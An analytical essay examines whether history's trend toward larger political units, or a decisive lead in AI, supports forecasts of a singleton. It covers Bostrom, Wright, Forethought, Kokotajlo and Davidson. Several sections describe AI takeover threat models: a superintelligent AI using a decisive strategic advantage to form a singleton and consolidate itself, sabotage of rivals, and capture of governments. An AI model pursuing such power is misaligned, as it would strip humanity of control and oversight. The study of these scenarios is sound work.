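# The Argument from History in Forecasts of an AI Singleton

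## What a singleton is and what reasons are given for expecting one

A singleton is a world order in which a single decision-making agency stands at the highest level. The term appears mostly in writing about the long-term future and advanced AI. No singleton has ever existed on Earth, where people have always been divided among many independent bands, cities, empires or states. Some writers expect one to arise, partly for historical reasons. Human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states, and states have since set up international bodies, so these writers infer that a single authority for the whole world will come next. Their other reasons are mostly about technology, above all the chance that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI could overpower everyone else. Writers often present the historical and technological reasons as one case, but a person can accept either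 and reject the other.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to world politics in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002). The appendix describes how humanity might lose everything it values without any sudden disaster. In its scenario, future populations compete freely, and those that never put effort into play or hobbies keep outgrowing the rest. A society could tax the faster-growing populations to protect the others, but societies that didn't would then outgrow it. Bostrom suggested preventing this through an order with "only one independent agent" at the top. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) develops the argument at length. It argues that a local power can set rules for its own people, but selection then starts again among the powers themselves, and only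 an authority without outside competitors escapes it. The concept was therefore originally about the absence of rivals, and government was only one way to achieve that.

The definition that later writers repeat is two years younger. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note from 2005, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and gives it two powers:

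1. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy.
2. It can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Many governments tax people and draw borders, but none has ever been able to rule out every coup, revolution and invasion, so preventing all threats is a much harder condition to meet. Both conditions concern what the agency could do, and in practice it may do very little.

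Whether a government is a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton without itself changing, if a settlement on Mars declared independence.

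### Why a world government is only one kind

A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than people at thinking in general, would also be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a human mind that someone copies onto a computer and enhances until it becomes superintelligent and takes over the world. His 2004 paper also lists a stable alliance of leading powers.

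Some of the cases involve no ruler or central government. If all sufficiently advanced people and cultures came to hold basically the same values, Bostrom would count the values together with their holders as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also spread worldwide if its followers treated one another better than they treated outsiders. Once enough people followed it and could check on one another, the rest of the world would join out of self-interest, because they would be better off as members. If the code were also detailed enough to make world society act toward common goals, the result would be a singleton.

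According to Bostrom, a singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and need not be an enormous bureaucracy. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might only guarantee security, so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it in daily life. Each of these singletons could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back but each party does better by going ahead. An arms race is the usual example. Bostrom also gives the example of a race to colonize space in which the competitors use up the resources they are competing for.

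A world state is one government with a legitimate monopoly on organized force over the whole Earth. A moral code has no government, and a hidden machine might have no legitimacy, yet either could be a singleton. A world state could also fail to be a singleton. For example, if its own generals could overthrow it next year, it would not meet the condition about internal threats.

The United Nations is not a singleton, because the agencies at the highest level are still the states, of which there are nearly two hundred. Bostrom describes the United Nations and the League of Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at "limited forms of world government". But the United Nations cannot tax anyone and relies on dues from member states, which sometimes pay late. It has no standing army, only troops that members lend it, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto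 action against itself.

The entry for "singleton" on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's work, one commenter held that the original papers only required the power to halt evolutionary competition wherever it occurs, which is much less than world domination. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with such limited power would not be very important, and that he wasn't sure what it would even mean. Christiano's position seems stronger, because an agency that could hold back competition everywhere, even when states objected, would already have to be able to overrule every state.

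AI-safety writing tends to use the word more narrowly. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of that writing appears, gives two examples. One is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) that has gone through a runaway burst of improvement, and the other is a world government with mind control and surveillance technology. Both qualify, but neither suggests that a widely shared moral code could qualify too. The breadth of the term matters for judging forecasts, because the more arrangements count as a singleton, the more easily a prediction of one can come true.

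### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. In 2002 Bostrom called this an open question. In the later note he still calls it open, but adds that in his opinion the hypothesis is "more likely true than not", though he gives no figure.

The hypothesis is loosely worded. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a singleton ten thousand years from now would satisfy it. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes machines that people build, even machines that have replaced people. Taken literally, "form" would cover a singleton that collapsed after a decade. The hypothesis would be false if intelligent life went extinct before forming a singleton, spread so widely through space that no agency could ever control it all, or remained permanently divided among several balanced powers. A divided world, in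 this century or any other, shows only that a singleton hasn't formed yet.

Bostrom sets no deadline for his claim that a singleton is more likely than not to form. Suppose the chance of one forming were 1 percent in each century and never changed. The chance of one forming within a hundred centuries would then be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Bostrom does not argue this way, and a constant chance is a crude assumption, in part because extinction would end any chance of a singleton forming. Still, without a deadline, "more likely than not" is a less striking claim than it sounds. A forecast that a singleton will form within a few decades needs far stronger support.

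### Five reasons, without weights

Bostrom's note gives these reasons for taking the hypothesis seriously:

1. Human political organization has grown in scale over the long run (the integration trend), and extrapolating the trend leads to a singleton.
2. Some technologies might help one to form, among them better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI, while others, such as widespread cryptography, might make the centrally controlled kinds harder to build.
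3. An agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with molecular precision) could use it to stop others from catching up.
4. Demand for global coordination could grow as the problems become more pressing, particularly after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars.
5. A singleton that had formed might be permanently stable, if its surveillance and security technologies could prevent challenges from within.

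He also grants that if a singleton would cost more than it was worth, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

Bostrom does not say how much each reason contributes to his estimate. That is fair enough in a seven-page note written mainly to introduce a concept, but it leaves unclear how far "more likely than not" should fall if a historian showed that the integration trend is an illusion, or that it is real but has no bearing on the final step. His text is compatible with a drop to one in three and with almost no change. The summary on LessWrong doesn't help, since it keeps the trend and the technologies, in that order, and leaves out the growing demand for coordination and the stability of the result.

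The five reasons also can't simply be added up as independent evidence. Permanent stability would make a singleton matter more if one formed, but it does not help bring one about. AI appears in both the list of helpful technologies and the decisive lead. And if the need to coordinate drove the integration trend, then treating the trend and the growing demand for coordination as separate reasons counts one cause twice.

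### Decisive leads, explosions and multipolar worlds

In forecasts about AI, an *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capability grows much faster than before. The research produces better systems, which speed it up further. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Nuclear-armed states can destroy one another, but none of them rules the world. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could also choose not to form a singleton. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*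 (2026), a short research note that its publisher describes as closer to work in progress, includes the possibility that such a project would hand power back, for example by releasing its models for anyone to use.

The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, a lasting world in which several powers exist and none can overrule the rest. It has to be lasting to count as an alternative, because people who predict a singleton accept that the world is multipolar now. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, uses the term for any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That would include some worlds that Bostrom might call singletons, such as one where a hundred independent countries all live under the same self-enforcing code. Such an arrangement has the powers of a singleton if the other countries can reliably stop any one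 of them from leaving.

### Three questions that forecasts run together

People who predict a singleton may mean that one will form at some point, that one will form soon because of AI, or that an AI will be in charge of it. The first prediction could be true without the other two. For example, a federation that slowly grew into a singleton over eight hundred years would make the singleton hypothesis true with hardly any help from AI. The second could be true without the third if a government used AI to conquer its rivals next decade and humans remained in charge.

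In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) expects that AGI, if anyone achieves it, would improve itself so rapidly that it could set up its own world government. He thinks it would probably do so, both to stabilize the world and to consolidate itself. He is therefore claiming that a singleton is likely, that it is near, and that it would be a machine. Each claim needs its own argument. Rapid self-improvement, if it happens, affects the timing, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would control the resulting system.

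A Forethought note lists several possible outcomes after AGI, including little change, a takeover by an AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and an enlightened global response. It then examines another, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. This would require an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. The scenario also assumes that the builders can make the AI follow their intentions, so people end up in charge. The note argues that a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more hard power and can step in.

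In a third treatment, *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider only AI singletons. They ask how probable it is that a single superintelligence will shape the future (a "unipolar" future), given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. They model this as a race between the first such system, which needs time to prepare an attack, and the next one, which needs time to catch up and prepare a defense. Their question is narrower than Bostrom's, because a human world government that prevented anyone from building such systems would be a singleton but would fall outside their calculation.

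| Forecast | Does a singleton form? | Soon, because of AI? | Who is in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | More likely than not, eventually | No date; AI is one route among several | Humans, a machine, or no ruler at all |
| Straus | Likely, if AGI arrives | Yes | The AI |
| Forethought | One possibility, worth taking seriously | Yes, given a large enough intelligence explosion | Whoever governs the first AGI project |
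| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Depends on lag, attack and defense times | Takes the arrival of AGI as given | The AI |

The integration trend is relevant to only one column of this table, the one about whether a singleton forms at all. The trend describes human political units over thousands of years, so it can't be used to predict whether the last step will come in the 2030s or the 4030s, and none of those units has been a machine. At most, it could support the claim that one authority will eventually govern the world.

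## The view that history is heading toward a single top authority

In the 2004 paper where he argued that only a singleton could control human evolution, Bostrom used history to answer the objection that the world's states are not about to merge. He thought it would be a mistake to judge the prospects of a singleton by "ephemeral trends in current international affairs", since new technologies may change the conditions that shape politics. He also wrote that the long-term trend is toward wider human coordination and political integration, and that if it continues, "the logical culmination is a singleton".

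Bostrom is right that the news is a poor guide to a trend this slow. In 1850 an attempt to unify Germany had just failed, and Italy was still a collection of separate states. By 1871 each was a single country. But the same argument can be used to dismiss evidence against the forecast. There are far more independent states now than in 1945, and if that increase counts as ephemeral, it is hard to know what wouldn't. He doesn't say how long a reversal would have to last before it counted against the trend.

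Two years later, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom described the trend as a sequence from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organizations, regional alliances and "various international governance structures". He wrote, "Extrapolation of this trend points to the creation of a singleton". *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 handbook chapter by Bostrom, contains a third version, which starts with tribes and ends with the European Union and some "very partial and limited forms of global governance". There he calls a singleton only "one possibility".

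These lists simplify history. The 2009 list puts empires after nations, although Rome ruled an empire long before France was a nation, so the order is by size, not date. The last items also differ in kind from the earlier ones. A city-state lost its independence when a kingdom absorbed it, but France remained independent when it joined the United Nations. The European Union is somewhere in between, because its law binds its members but a member can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Someone could accept every step up to the nation state and still doubt that the later items belong to the same series.

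The 2009 chapter also contains a good general argument for expecting some large change. Bostrom attacks what he calls the static view, on which technology and culture will change but the basic conditions of human life will not. This view implies that humanity reached its final condition only recently, at a time when things seem to be changing faster than ever. Bostrom is discussing human life as a whole, but the argument also applies to politics. Modern sovereign states are a few centuries old, and it would be an odd coincidence if they were the last form of political organization. This is a reason to expect that something will replace them, but not that the replacement will be larger, since smaller or overlapping units would also be a change.

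All three texts cite *Nonzero* (1999), by the journalist Robert Wright, for the claim that the trend exists. Bostrom called the book "a persuasive case" in 2004. He cites no source for the further step from the trend to a singleton.

### Wright's explanation of the trend

Wright starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game everyone can gain or lose together. Wright's *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001), a reprint of the book's introduction, gives the example of the three Apollo 13 astronauts trying to get their damaged spacecraft home in 1970, when any outcome would be equally good or equally bad for all of them. Most real dealings, such as those between a merchant and a customer, mix the two kinds.

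Technology matters because it creates new games of the second kind. Suppose that two villages on a river each stand to lose crops worth 80 days of labor to floods. Until somebody knows how to build a dike, the villages have nothing to cooperate about. After that, a dike that protects both might take 100 days of labor. Neither village will build it alone, because it would work 100 days to save 80. If they split the work, each works 50 days to save 80 and gains 30. But half a dike protects nobody, so a village that does its share while the other stays home wastes 50 days. The villages need a way to make sure both do their share, perhaps a joint council, a treaty or a common chief.

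Wright thinks the basic pattern of history is that new technologies allow richer forms of non-zero-sum interaction, and social structures then evolve that turn this potential into actual gains. He thinks the process had started by 15,000 years ago and has repeated since, each time embedding people in larger webs of interdependence. A Carnegie Endowment (2001) summary of his argument describes a positive feedback loop in which social complexity and non-zero-sum games grow together. The loop matters for the forecast because it gives a reason to expect this growth to continue rather than level off.

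According to a reader's review of the book at OpEdNews, merging into larger units helps groups compete in war and business, and a larger market with more division of labor is more productive. So groups that organize to capture these gains tend to grow, and their neighbors copy them or lose ground.

None of this requires goodwill. Wright grants that the powerful have often exploited the weak, and claims only that mutual benefit has outweighed exploitation over the long run. Whether he is right hardly matters for a forecast of how large political units will become, because an empire that grew by conquest is as much a part of the integration trend as a federation that its members chose to join. But it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes the final unit will be pleasant to live in.

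Wright uses "destiny" in the book's subtitle, *The Logic of Human Destiny*, to mean a very likely outcome rather than an inevitable one. He compares it to the destiny of a poppy seed, which is to become a poppy even though some seeds end up on bagels. He describes the turmoil of the late 1990s as a storm before a calm, in which the world reaches a new equilibrium "at a level of organization higher than any past equilibrium". The alternative, he says, is that "we could blow up the world". Neither a nuclear war nor a long but temporary period of disorder would therefore refute his claim.

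### Extrapolation with and without a cause

Wright credits the French philosopher Henri Bergson and the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin with seeing before him that life tends toward greater complexity. He also credits Teilhard with seeing the same tendency in human societies and with anticipating globalization by the middle of the twentieth century. But he objects to their explanations. Bergson attributed evolution to a mysterious "vital force", and Teilhard thought that history was moving toward an Omega Point outside time and space. Wright wanted to explain the same trend without mysticism, through a cause that scientists could examine.

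Knowing the cause of a trend helps predict when it should stop. Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population growth would always drag the poor back down to subsistence, and two centuries of rising incomes seem to have refuted him. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom explains the rise partly by the slowness of human reproduction and by people having fewer children than they could support. If minds could one day copy themselves instantly, he argues, population could outrun the economy and incomes could fall back to subsistence. By the same reasoning, the trend toward integration should last only as long as its causes do.

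Put together from Bostrom and Wright, the argument in its strongest form has six premises:

1. Over thousands of years, the scale of human political organization has grown.
2. It grew because new technologies created gains that people could get only by organizing on a larger scale, and because groups that did so grew or found imitators.
3. New technologies will go on creating such gains until some of them require organization across the whole planet.
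4. People will build the organization that those gains require.
5. That organization will be a singleton.
6. No catastrophe will end the process first.

If all six are true, a singleton will eventually form. Bare extrapolation is a much shorter argument. It takes the growth of political organization as a fact and assumes that it will continue until only one unit is left. Its only evidence is that the growth hasn't stopped yet, which doesn't show whether a limit is close. An argument that includes a cause can be checked by asking whether technology is still creating gains from larger organization and whether people are still managing to capture them.

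On their own, Bostrom's sentences about the trend only extrapolate from the past. He brings in a cause by citing Wright and, in the 2006 note, by separately pointing to the growing need to solve global problems. The longer version of the argument is therefore a fair reading of him, though he never sets it out.

The claim that some gains now require planetary organization is probably the easiest of the forward-looking premises to accept. *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, a review of *Nonzero* in the Wilson Quarterly, lists environmental destruction, disease and terrorism among the problems that people would try to solve on the largest possible scale. Whether people will build the organization is less certain, since a group can fail to build a dike even when every member wants one.

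The weakest premise is that the result would be a singleton. The two villages could agree every spring on how to divide the labor and remain two villages. Wright's examples of rules moving above the nation state, which OpEdNews quotes from the book, include tax policy, accounting standards, environmental policy and policing. Countries can share accounting standards without a single world authority. According to OpEdNews, the result needn't be a single world government, and The Wilson Quarterly reports that Wright didn't build his theory to argue for one.

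Wright still doesn't argue for a single top authority. In a podcast conversation on *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he discusses whether his view amounts to world government. He prefers the phrase "global governance", partly because it annoys people less, but also because "world government" suggests centralization, which he considers dangerous. He wants arrangements that are as decentralized as possible and give the world's nations a continuing say. He also points out that if a world authority became totalitarian, it would have no rivals.

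So Wright, who supplies the cause of the trend, stops short of the conclusion Bostrom draws from it. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to close part of the gap, since even a web of treaties could qualify if it had the power to keep every country in. But Wright is reluctant to grant that power, and his mechanism doesn't imply that it has to exist. Cooperation could spread over the whole planet and deepen for centuries while every country remained able to leave.

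### Causes that would produce a single authority

Other proposed causes lead more directly to one authority. In 2003 the political scientist Alexander Wendt called a world state "inevitable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, his reason is the struggle for recognition among states with no authority above them. The idea is roughly that people and groups want others to acknowledge them as equals and will fight when others refuse. Recognition that a neighbor can withdraw at will is never secure, so the struggle continues until a common authority guarantees recognition for everyone. Unlike a shared accounting standard, guaranteed recognition does seem to require someone with the power to enforce it.

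The encyclopedia describes Wendt as somewhat of an outlier and says that practically nobody in the surrounding debates endorses setting up a coercive, centralized world government. Scholars have gradually moved to the idea of global governance instead, much as Wright has. Their preference for this milder goal shows that people who accept the need for more cooperation among states often see no need for a single authority over them. It isn't evidence about what will happen, since a world state could form whether or not scholars endorsed it.

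Bostrom's 2004 paper contains another candidate, which he doesn't connect to the historical trend. He imagines technologically advanced beings fighting a general war for resources. Human alliances shift, but these beings might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove it, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Rival coalitions would bid for the support of the uncommitted until one coalition won. Since its members couldn't defect, the winning coalition would in effect be a global regime able to enforce basic laws on them, which Bostrom counts as a kind of singleton.

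In this story, competition leads to a single authority because the winners have no rivals left. Past empires also grew by defeating rivals, but their generals and provinces could always change sides, and many did. The story therefore depends on a technology for making commitments permanent, which nobody has. Bostrom says it also assumes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon. He presents the war as a wasteful and risky detour, and would rather reach the same result by creating a singleton directly.

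### AI as the next technology in the series

Wright has since applied his argument to AI in *The God Test*. In a review, George Scialabba (2026) describes the book's argument as similar to that of *Nonzero*, but about the present moment in AI. The book revives Teilhard's idea of the noosphere, a layer of thought around the planet made up of human minds and their technology. Undark (2026) quotes Wright's proposal that people think seriously about a future "global brain" whose neurons increasingly include AIs as well as human brains.

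The practical part of the case is easier to assess. *The future arrived this week* (Wright, 2026), an April newsletter, discusses the announcement of Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, said had found unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. Wright argues that countries cannot adequately govern such a technology on their own. An American ban on dangerous hacking tools wouldn't protect Americans from tools built elsewhere, and the same goes for AI that helps people make biological weapons. As with the dike, each country can feel safe only if it has some confidence that things are under control in the others.

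Wright thinks existing treaties are not enough because few are global, many have no means of enforcement, and compliance is patchy. He wants more ambitious institutions, supported by a "true global community" harmonious enough to stop fighting the usual wars.

In *Nonzero*, Wright gave the higher level of organization very high odds. In 2026 he says that the logic of technology pushes people toward more international governance if they respond rationally, but he doesn't predict that they will. "I'm just saying this is what I think needs to happen", he tells the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith in *The God Test*, a published interview named after the book.

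Goldsmith doubts that it can happen. He calls the existing treaty against biological weapons a failure. Research that could produce such weapons also has peaceful uses, much of it goes on in companies and universities, and cheating is very hard to detect. Yet he thinks biological weapons are among the easiest risks on Wright's list to address. He also rejects the Western alliance in the Cold War as a model, because the United States paid for much of it and protected the other members, whereas a bargain over AI might eventually have to include some 190 states. He says agreements of this kind take decades to build and "we don't have decades".

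Wright concedes much of this. He replies that the biological weapons treaty has no enforcement mechanism even on paper, while the chemical weapons treaty at least provides for sanctions. He also thinks that a catastrophe, or preferably a near miss, could change what governments will accept, and that people respond more strongly to a threat that seems alive, as AI does, than to one like climate change. He points to two changes that followed from Mythos within months: new talks between the United States and China about AI, and voluntary government review of new American models. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), a blog review, is a little more hopeful than Goldsmith. It grants that a change of heart among political leaders would be implausible in normal times, but notes that outside threats often end tribal fights.

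Goldsmith's point about time is the most damaging to the historical argument. Wright's mechanism depends on people building new institutions after a technology arrives, but it doesn't specify how quickly they do so. Over centuries, a slow response may be good enough. But if a technology can do irreversible harm within ten years, the mechanism offers no assurance that the institutions will be built in time, even if it is entirely correct about the past.

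A forecaster could also use the trend to predict that an AI will end up governing the world, which Wright does not predict. The forecaster would attribute the fall in the number of sovereign units over the past ten thousand years to better communications, production and armies. AI should improve all of these, so strong states or blocs would absorb the rest faster than before. Governments that handed more decisions to AI would outcompete those that held back, and the process would end with a single AI sovereign unless civilization collapsed first.

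Some forces work against consolidation. Rulers rarely give up power willingly, and legislatures are slow to change anything. AI may also spread power instead of concentrating it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and alter them, and Wright says that such models "pretty much defy centralized control by definition". A forecaster who calls a single authority inevitable has to know that the forces of consolidation are stronger than these. The historical trend can't show this, because it reflects the balance of forces when the new technologies were writing, roads and gunpowder. Even if a single authority did emerge, people could still be in charge of it.

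## The view that a decisive lead in AI is enough by itself

The argument from a decisive lead in AI doesn't depend on the integration trend. Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fifth chapter, he considers whether the front-runner in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Bostrom's argument

The chapter starts from the speed of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted only days or weeks, Bostrom thinks the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had begun, since two projects are unlikely to begin a takeoff in the same week. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. For anything in between, the outcome depends on how far apart the projects are. Earlier technology races give a rough idea of the gaps to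 expect. The United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Either lead would be long enough to complete a three-week takeoff but not a ten-year one.

Bostrom then argues that the lead may grow, though he doesn't deny that followers could catch up, as they usually do because copying is easier than inventing. He expects a point, which he calls the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Each success after that makes a project's AI better at research, while projects that haven't reached the crossover still rely on people. If the leader also keeps its methods secret, a takeoff of a few weeks gives spies very little time to steal them.

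Finally, the leader uses its lead to suppress its rivals. Bostrom gives several reasons a government in this position might hold back, as the United States did while it alone had atomic weapons. Its leaders might doubt that they would win, feel bound by rules against conquest, disagree among themselves, or decide that they would lose too much in winning. He thinks few of these reasons would restrain a superintelligent machine. It could estimate its chances better, and its copies would have less reason to distrust one another. So he expects an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would probably use it to form a singleton. A project that people still controlled would be harder to predict.

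The argument depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff. If the takeoff takes two weeks, one project will almost certainly be ahead. It is harder to explain how a lead in AI research would give that project control over armies and factories that belong to other people.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

Forethought has a more political version of the argument, in five steps:

1. The builders of the first AGI can make it follow the intentions they give it.
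2. They have to choose whose intentions those are. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word, including on changes to any constitution that the AGI follows. The board then controls the AGI and all the later systems that the project builds.
3. A large enough intelligence explosion soon turns AGI into superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others quickly check it.
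5. The project therefore decides what happens to the world next.

The fourth step is the most speculative, as Forethought admits. In this step, Forethought imagines a project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy, raises its own army very quickly and disarms every other military without bloodshed. The project might also stop others from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force, and claim the resources of space before anyone else.

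How likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is how fast capabilities improve. Scale is how long the fast progress can continue, and so how capable the final system is. Concentration is how little the project depends on outsiders, such as foreign chipmakers. A shortfall in any one could stop the project. A very fast explosion might run out of improvements after a few months, so that rivals caught up. One that went on for years might depend on chips from abroad, and the chipmakers could then bargain for a share of control. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast, sustained and concentrated an explosion would be, but that current evidence can't rule out an extreme version of all three. This is a good reason to prepare for the scenario, but it doesn't make it probable.

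Other countries could also threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the project shared its model's trained parameters. Forethought thinks these threats would be less likely to work against a project run by several governments, which would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain. An international project could therefore make a de facto world government more likely. Forethought still prefers one, because several governments could stop any one of them from turning the project into an autocracy.

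None of these steps involves the integration trend. Forethought doesn't mention bands, chiefdoms or empires. It discusses the past mainly in its recommendations, where it cites the satellite organization Intelsat as a precedent for temporary governing arrangements. The argument would be just as strong if human political units had been shrinking for the past ten thousand years.

### How long the lead has to last

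A small lead can become decisive through self-improvement only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than the lead lasts. Suppose two projects are on the same path, six months apart, and capability doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the other project. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 2^26, or about 67 million, times. The calculation treats capability as a single number and doesn't measure how much power a factor of 64 would give the leader, but it shows why people who agree that the leader will be six months ahead can disagree completely about the consequences.

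Early writing about intelligence explosions often assumed doubling times of hours or even seconds, on the idea that a machine would think at the speed of a computer chip. Today's systems are much slower, and training a successor can take several months. A project with a six-month lead and a three-month training run would have time for only two rounds of improvement. An AI that could improve itself without training a new model would have time for many more, so the condition could still be met.

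The leader also has to turn its capability into dominance before the next project catches up. Sabotaging rivals' computers might take days, but winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips probably would too. The quicker methods are mostly hostile, so a close race makes a peaceful route to a singleton especially hard.

### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff

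The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a slow takeoff could produce a decisive lead. He grants his opponents' assumption that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with progress spread among many projects. He points out that since the Industrial Revolution, military technology has often become obsolete within decades. For example, the best fleets of 1850 could not have fought the iron-hulled steamships of 1860. He therefore thinks that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

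Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could keep one without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. It would use everything its rivals published and keep its own discoveries secret. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints, but Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than a single laboratory, and over many more years. He put the chance that one project would get the ability to take over at 30 percent or more, even on his opponents' assumptions.

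Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 30 ideas that nobody else has. If its rivals find 10 ideas a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas put it less than four months ahead. Faster progress may shorten the lead a project needs, but it also shortens the lead it has. A leader can avoid this problem if it makes most of the progress itself, but mostly can't if it gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, as in Kokotajlo's example.

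"My original argument was wrong", he wrote. He still thinks that a short lead could be decisive if a project managed to keep it, and that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company. He also points out that a company needn't defeat a government in a war if it can gain control of the government by lobbying and less honest methods.

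Kokotajlo (2020) uses history differently than Bostrom does in his argument about integration. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* covers three conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small forces, and Afonso de Albuquerque took key trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. European diseases killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, so the first two cases are hard to interpret, but disease didn't help Albuquerque in the same way.

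These conquests are precedents, and a few clear cases are enough to show that a small group with modest advantages can sometimes defeat a much larger society. An argument from the integration trend requires far more evidence, because it has to show that the trend has held for thousands of years and give a reason to think it will continue. But precedents also prove less. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases don't prove anything about AI. The conquests also didn't produce a singleton, because Spain and Portugal remained rivals of each other and of the rest of Europe. In his later review, Kokotajlo says that power has become more concentrated over time, which is closer to a trend. But he mentions this as a puzzle, because it seems to conflict with his corrected model, and doesn't use it as a premise.

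### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking or sabotaging anyone. In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

His first argument is about *superexponential* growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then spend its output on making more labor, which would produce more output, and so on. He notes that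 most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

His simplest model gives output after t years as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 1, the leader starts with an output of 1/10, and the follower starts with 1/11. After t years, the leader's output is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t).

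| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 | 1.1 |

The follower reaches every level of output exactly one year after the leader, but that year matters more as growth speeds up. At the start, the leader is growing by 10 percent a year and the follower by 9 percent. By year 9 the rates are 100 and 50 percent. The leader produces 99 percent of their combined output only in the last four days before year 10, when the formula gives an infinite output. No real economy can do that, so growth has to level off at some point. If it leveled off at year 9, the leader would be twice as rich as the follower at that point, and the follower would catch up a year later.

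Davidson considers several things that could block the argument, including trade. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of the whole trading bloc is what matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the rest of the world traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A leader would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is achievable. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

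No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover how to make the chipmaking machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if output were doubling every year or every few weeks, the leader would soon recover, and it might accept the loss in return for permanent dominance.

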